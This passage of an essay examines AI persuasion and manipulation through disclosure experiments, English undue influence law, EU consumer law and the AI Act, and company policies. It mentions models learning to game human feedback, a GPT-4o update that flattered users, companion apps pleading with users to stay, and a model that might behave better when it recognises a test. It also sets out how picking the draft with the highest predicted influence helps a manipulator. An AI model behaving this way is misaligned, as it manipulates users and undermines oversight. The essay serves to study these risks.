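An LLM judge scored the simulated listeners at 81 out of 100 for resemblance to people, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated users. However, a simulated listener can resemble people in general without accurately representing a particular customer, and the judge was itself a language model.

### Who else could use the estimate

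A record that someone is lonely, frightened or easily persuaded is sensitive even if she never said so. A company can limit the risk by using the estimate during the chat and then deleting it. It can also do without a personal profile, since adding one hardly improved the predictions in Shen and colleagues' study.

The larger problem is that the same estimate helps a manipulator, and deletion doesn't solve that. Researchers are already building persuasive agents that make such estimates. The agent in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) infers the listener's beliefs from the dialogue, and the one in *MA²P* (2026) also infers the listener's desires.

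A manipulator can also make do with a much worse estimate than a shield can. Suppose a model writes 12 drafts whose real effects on the listener vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with those effects. The best of 12 random draws lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so sending the draft with the highest prediction adds

0.4 × 1.63 × 5 ≈ 3.3 points

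of influence on average. The manipulator profits even though many individual predictions are wrong. A shield that was wrong as often would let some people come to harm and block messages that others needed.

A firm could give the estimate to the filter but not to the sales assistant. The separation would have to cover training too, because an assistant trained on which of its replies the filter blocks can gradually learn what the filter has inferred about each kind of customer.

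### Labels on written arguments

A company can also tell people more about who wrote a message, and the most common proposal is to label AI-generated text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. Each person read an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

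The arguments raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). It made no significant difference compared with the human label either, although older readers responded somewhat less favorably to the AI label. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so that any effect of the label would be easier to detect.

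Some earlier studies found that labels matter. In one experiment, cited in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured how much people changed their minds. The results are compatible, because people can rate an argument lower and still change their minds as much after reading it. The label in the Gallegos study called the AI an expert, so a plainer label might have a different effect.

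### Revealing the aim

A label discloses who or what wrote a message but not its purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared disclosing identity with disclosing purpose in live conversations. The study took place in July 2026, a week before the EU began requiring that people be told when they are talking to an AI. In it, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6. The chatbot had instructions to win support for an assigned position with facts and evidence, without telling the user that this was its goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of two to six rounds.

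The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first saw no disclosure. The second saw a card before the chat that identified their partner as an AI chatbot, and a banner that repeated this throughout. The third group's card also stated which position the chatbot would try to make them support, quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, and explained that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions. Their banner added that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion.

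| Disclosure | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label had practically no effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards. But it told them little they didn't know, because 98% of the group without a label also realised they were talking to an AI.

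Revealing the aim cut the shift by about half. Compared with the label alone, it reduced the shift by an estimated 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 issues. People who were told the aim reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5% openly disagreed in the chat, compared with about 7% in the other two groups. They didn't cut the conversation short. They also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

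The chatbot was the same in all three groups, and its server never received information about which card a person had seen, so its replies could differ only because people wrote different things to it. The researchers halved the chatbot's influence by changing what people knew, without any rule about what it could write. A text filter could not have predicted that difference in influence from the opening message.

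### Limits of disclosure

The third card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. People may have reacted mainly to the instruction to hide the goal. A company that announced its chatbot's aim would have no reason to keep that instruction, so its card might have a weaker effect.

Disclosure did not detectably protect people in *Just the Facts* or in the index fund experiment. The subjects differ, and a card that quotes a chatbot's instructions is a more direct warning than a note that a bank has an interest.

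Participants in the UK experiment also had to spend at least ten seconds on the card, which people rarely do with a notice on a website. If every sales chat opened with such a card, people might stop reading it. On the other hand, people outside an experiment can refuse to chat, while the study required everyone to complete two rounds. The researchers deliberately chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, and tested one model with one style of argument.

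A smaller shift isn't always better, because the card lowers trust in good arguments as well as bad ones. An honest vaccination campaign would lose as much trust as a dishonest one. The card also doesn't supply missing facts. If the rental site announced that its assistant promotes driving, the uninformed customer would have a reason to doubt the assistant but still wouldn't know that driving is more dangerous.

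Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose can mislead, and they want such statements to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the card with the chatbot's actual instructions. But if a model has learned to steer people because training rewarded steering, that aim may not appear in its instructions. The rental firm could publish its assistant's full instructions, and they might contain only a request to be polite, accurate and helpful.

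## How law and company policy judge influence

A court can look at more than an assistant's messages and instructions because it hears the case after the influence has taken place. It can question the person affected and find out what she gave up and who gained. English judges have relied on such evidence for over two centuries to undo gifts and contracts, including some that involved no lie or threat.

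### Undue influence in English law

*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) describes the leading case, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood, the Sisters of the Poor. She joined it, accepted its rules of poverty and obedience, and gave its head, Miss Skinner, money and railway stock that she had inherited from her father. She left in 1879 and sued six years later to recover £10,171.

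The appeal judges found that nobody had put excessive pressure on Allcard and that Skinner had not used the gifts for personal gain. They still found undue influence, partly because Allcard had received too little independent advice and could not seek any outside the order without Skinner's consent. She lost the case because she had waited too long to sue. Lord Justice Cotton explained that courts intervene to prevent the abuse of influential relationships, not because the recipient has done something wrong. More than a century later, another appeal judge, Sir Martin Nourse, quoted his words and complained that misconceptions about the doctrine continued.

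The modern test comes from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each case a wife had pledged her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later claimed that he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls held that someone who alleges undue influence must prove it, but that two facts will normally be enough if the other side has no good answer:

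1. She trusted the other party with her financial affairs.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not account for it.

The other party then has to produce evidence that he did not abuse her trust, and the worse the transaction was for her, the stronger his explanation must be. Without the second condition, Lord Nicholls pointed out, a court would have to suspect every child's Christmas present to a parent. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence itself, so the claimant needn't prove she trusted the adviser. A bank and its customer don't normally have such a relationship.

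Independent advice can rebut a claim of undue influence, but only if it freed the giver from that influence, as the Court of Appeal required in *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004). Someone can understand exactly what she is giving away and still act under another person's influence, so a signed form confirming that she saw a solicitor may not be enough.

Suppose a man has confided in a companion app every night for a year and let it advise him about money, and he then spends £8,000 of his £10,000 savings on virtual gifts for his companion. He trusted the app with his finances, and ordinary motives hardly explain the purchase. If a court treated his trust in the chatbot as trust in the company that sold the gifts, the company would need evidence that he chose freely, such as proof that he had first discussed the purchase with his sister or a debt adviser. Treating it that way seems reasonable,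 because the company controls the chatbot and receives the money, but it would be a new step.

Another man could have an identical chat history and lose his claim because he is rich, or because his sister did advise him. The judge can treat the two men differently by looking at evidence beyond the transcript. The doctrine's main limit is that it only undoes transactions. It could return the £8,000, but it has no remedy for a woman who cuts off her sister because a chatbot encouraged her to. It wouldn't help the rental customer either, since she has no special relationship with the firm and hiring a car needs no explanation.

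### Accurate statements that mislead

Consumer law applies even without a relationship of trust. Under Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a business can mislead consumers even with factually correct information. It does so if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about matters such as a product's main characteristics or price, and likely to cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which borrow from this directive, note that an authority need not prove that anyone's decision changed.

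This comes close to describing the rental assistant's use of plane crash reports. But the customer's mistake is about flying, so a court would first have to decide whether the danger of the alternative is among the matters Article 6 lists. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including exaggerating the risk to a consumer's safety if she doesn't buy. But that entry requires a materially inaccurate claim, and the crash reports are accurate.

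The directive judges a message by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge applies this test without counting how many people the message misled. In the rental example, 95 customers in 100 can see the crashes in proportion. If the average consumer resembles them, the message may be lawful although it misleads the other five. A stricter test applies to messages that affect a clearly identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes it especially vulnerable, but the five have little in common except a gap in their knowledge. They might have a stronger case under a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

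A narrower rule in American securities law, part of Rule 10b-5, forbids a company to leave out an important fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company that stored heavy fuel oil had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone doesn't break this part of the rule, even when another regulation requires disclosure. The investors had to identify a statement that the silence made misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, but telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

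If a fund's chatbot tells an investor that the fund beat the market last year but omits that it trailed the market in each of the previous nine years, the statement could be a half-truth. A chatbot that never discussed performance would be safe under this rule. The investor would also have to prove that the company meant to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless. That is difficult if a model wrote the statement and nobody at the company saw it.

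An investigator can use the company's records to apply both rules. If the rental assistant had ten reports from drivers and quoted four, the records show which six it left out.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation by software directly. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they are the most detailed account of what an authority would have to prove.

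Article 5(1)(a) covers anyone who markets or uses an AI system that employs "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques. The European Commission includes techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, even if the system learned them in training without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. Its examples include systems that learn to game human feedback, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions against serious harm.

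The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it could apply to guilt trips as well as hidden influence. The Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that a person overlooks the rest. An assistant that shows only four favourable reports out of ten might be doing this. However, the Commission classes misdirection as subliminal, a term that doesn't fit well when the whole message is visible.

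The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Because an effect is enough, the authority doesn't have to prove intent. It does have to show that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision and so led her, or was likely to lead her, to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The Commission looks mainly at the likely effect on the average member of the group concerned, so the authority can use evidence that a live filter lacks, such as a randomised trial, to compare what people decide with and without the technique. Where a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, the authority may examine individual cases instead.

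Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, permanence and scale, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises would not normally be enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The ban still applies if the provider did not intend this but failed to take suitable precautions.

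The guidelines use two examples of companion apps to show what the ban covers. One app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, and could be illegal. The other uses a human-like design to hold people's interest but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so the ban doesn't cover it. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would help an authority with the first two elements, since they document the tactics and show that people stayed longer. But a minute or so of extra chat isn't significant harm, so the authority would need to follow users for months and show that repeated pleas made them lose sleep, money or friends.

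The harm requirement probably lets the rental assistant off as well. Suppose that driving 900 kilometres carries a risk of death of five in a million. The crash reports made customers 0.034 more likely to drive on average, so among a million customers they would cause 34,000 extra drives and

34,000 × 0.000005 = 0.17 deaths,

or about one death for every six million customers. (This ignores injuries and the much smaller risk of flying.) Death is certainly significant harm, but an authority would struggle to call it reasonably likely. Consumer law is the more promising route, because it has no such threshold.

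In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban requires outcome harm, not just process harm. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot bypasses their judgement, but it isn't banned because the Commission doesn't consider it likely to cause significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or particular social or economic situation. Here the authority doesn't have to prove that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because that ability may already be reduced. It still has to prove exploitation, distorted behaviour and significant harm. The ban covers, for example, a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous climbs and a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children.

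The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a vulnerability under this second ban, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting loneliness may break the first ban. The European Parliament's 2023 draft also protected people with known or predicted personality traits (quoted in Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*), but the final text doesn't mention these traits. Article 5(1)(b) therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that picks out unusually trusting adults, unless those adults also belong to a protected group.

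### Labels, model testing and companion apps

Other parts of the AI Act are easier to comply with and to check. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says this covers chatbots whatever their risk category. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed much of the Act but little of this article. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

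An inspector can check for the label by opening the chat. But Article 50 requires a company to disclose that the speaker is a machine, not the purpose of its messages. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion. The rental firm would comply by adding "You are chatting with an AI" above the crash reports.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, along with systems built into very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, which would include a rental site's chatbot that runs on another company's model. The Commission has also opened a tool for reporting suspected violations.

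The makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A company that signs must evaluate its models for this risk, state in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to run its own evaluations and issue fines.

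This duty concerns what a model could do to people, so trials like those of Akbulut and colleagues are suitable evidence. But its focus on large populations leaves a gap, because a model could be poor at political propaganda and still make a small number of users dependent on it.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. The law doesn't cover bots that only provide customer service, such as the rental assistant.

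Most of these duties concern text and procedures, which a regulator can verify without studying users. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that requirement. As a result, a message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" doesn't by itself break the law, as long as the user knows that a machine wrote it.

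### What companies promise

Company rules can cover influence that causes no provable harm. King describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model would reach this threshold if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold therefore concerns effects, and the company has released the materials for its human trials so that outsiders can repeat them. But success in one domain didn't predict success in another, so a model that did poorly in trials about food supplements could still be good at persuading someone to leave a partner. Because the threshold is also about misuse, it isn't clear whether it would cover a model that had learned to manipulate its users without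 instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, deals mainly with intent and text. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. An auditor could check for concealment by comparing a reply with the facts the model had available. It is less clear how the rule applies when the agenda belongs to the rental firm and the model only carries it out.

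The Model Spec also allows persuasive political writing for a general audience but not content crafted to manipulate particular individuals or groups. A reviewer can often tell from the user's request which kind it is. However, in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalising messages increased persuasion far less than instructing the model to supply facts. Privacy or other concerns may still justify a ban on targeting, but the rule doesn't restrict theSupply of facts to a general audience, which was the more effective method.

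OpenAI used to test for effects as well. Its Preparedness Framework covers severe risks that the company checks for before releasing a model. The first version, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the new criteria. The company said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

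This decision can reasonably be defended, because the framework is meant for catastrophic harm and most of the persuasion that researchers have measured was modest and faded within months. But none of the replacements requires a trial on people before release. Less than two weeks after the decision, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. A persuasion test might well have missed the flattery, but the episode counts against relying on a written standard of conduct without measuring compliance. OpenAI later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

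Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should not create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out.

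This is mostly a rule about intent and method. It would forbid Claude to mention the plane crashes to frighten the customer into driving, but allow it to mention them so that she checks her departure time. The two messages could be identical, so an auditor can't judge them from the text. The auditor could instead vary what the firm stands to gain and keep everything else the same. If Claude mentions the crashes when the firm rents cars but not when the firm sells flights, the prospect of a sale is probably influencing what Claude says. The auditor would need many conversations to be confident, and a model that recognised the test might behave better during it.

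Each company writes its own rules and can change them, as OpenAI did. Publishing the rules still helps, because researchers can then test whether a model behaves as its maker promised.

### Free speech and vague rules

A law against influence could easily end up banning persuasion. Fining companies whose chatbots changed people's minds too much would have the same faults as a filter that caps belief change, except that officials would decide which arguments may succeed. In the United States, such a law would probably violate the First Amendment, though courts have not settled how far the amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if a chatbot has no speech rights, its users have an interest in reading what it writes.

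Most of the laws described here reduce this danger by applying to something other than opinions. Undue influence concerns gifts or contracts, and the half-truth rules concern sales of goods or securities. The US Supreme Court has long held that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. The AI Act's ban is broader, but the European Commission exempts lawful persuasion, which it describes as giving accurate information, explaining the system's objectives and leaving people able to judge for themselves. Many AI sales assistants would fail the condition about explaining objectives, but that doesn't make them illegal without significant harm.

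Political persuasion is the hardest case, because there is no sale to regulate and no neutral authority on what is misleading. Requiring disclosure of the chatbot's aim seems safer than a ban, because people can still hear every argument and decide how much to discount it.

The other common complaint is that companies can't tell in advance what the law forbids. Franklin and colleagues made this complaint about the 2023 draft of the AI Act, which left its main terms undefined. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last condition would make the ban circular. To prove illegal manipulation, an authority has to show that the decision was not properly informed, and it could do so by pointing to the manipulation.

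Their point about preferences is stronger. A system could change what someone wants today and affect what she does only years later, so a ban on distorting people's behaviour might miss it. The Commission's guidelines mention how people form opinions and beliefs, but an authority must still connect the influence to a decision and to significant harm.

Some vagueness is unavoidable. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence could not be defined more precisely because people acquire and use influence in too many ways. A precise list would also be as easy to evade as a filter's list of banned phrases. But a judge who wrongly finds undue influence reverses only one transaction, while an authority that misapplies Article 5 could fine a company up to €700 million if its turnover is €10 billion. A cautious company might respond by having its assistant avoid every sensitive subject.

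The Commission interprets the bans narrowly and lists precautions that count in a company's favour, such as clear disclosure, user controls and adherence to industry standards. It could also state what kind of trial, with how many people and over how many months, it would accept as evidence that a chatbot doesn't appreciably impair its users' decisions. Companies would then know what to measure before release, and authorities would have better evidence than transcripts to examine afterwards.
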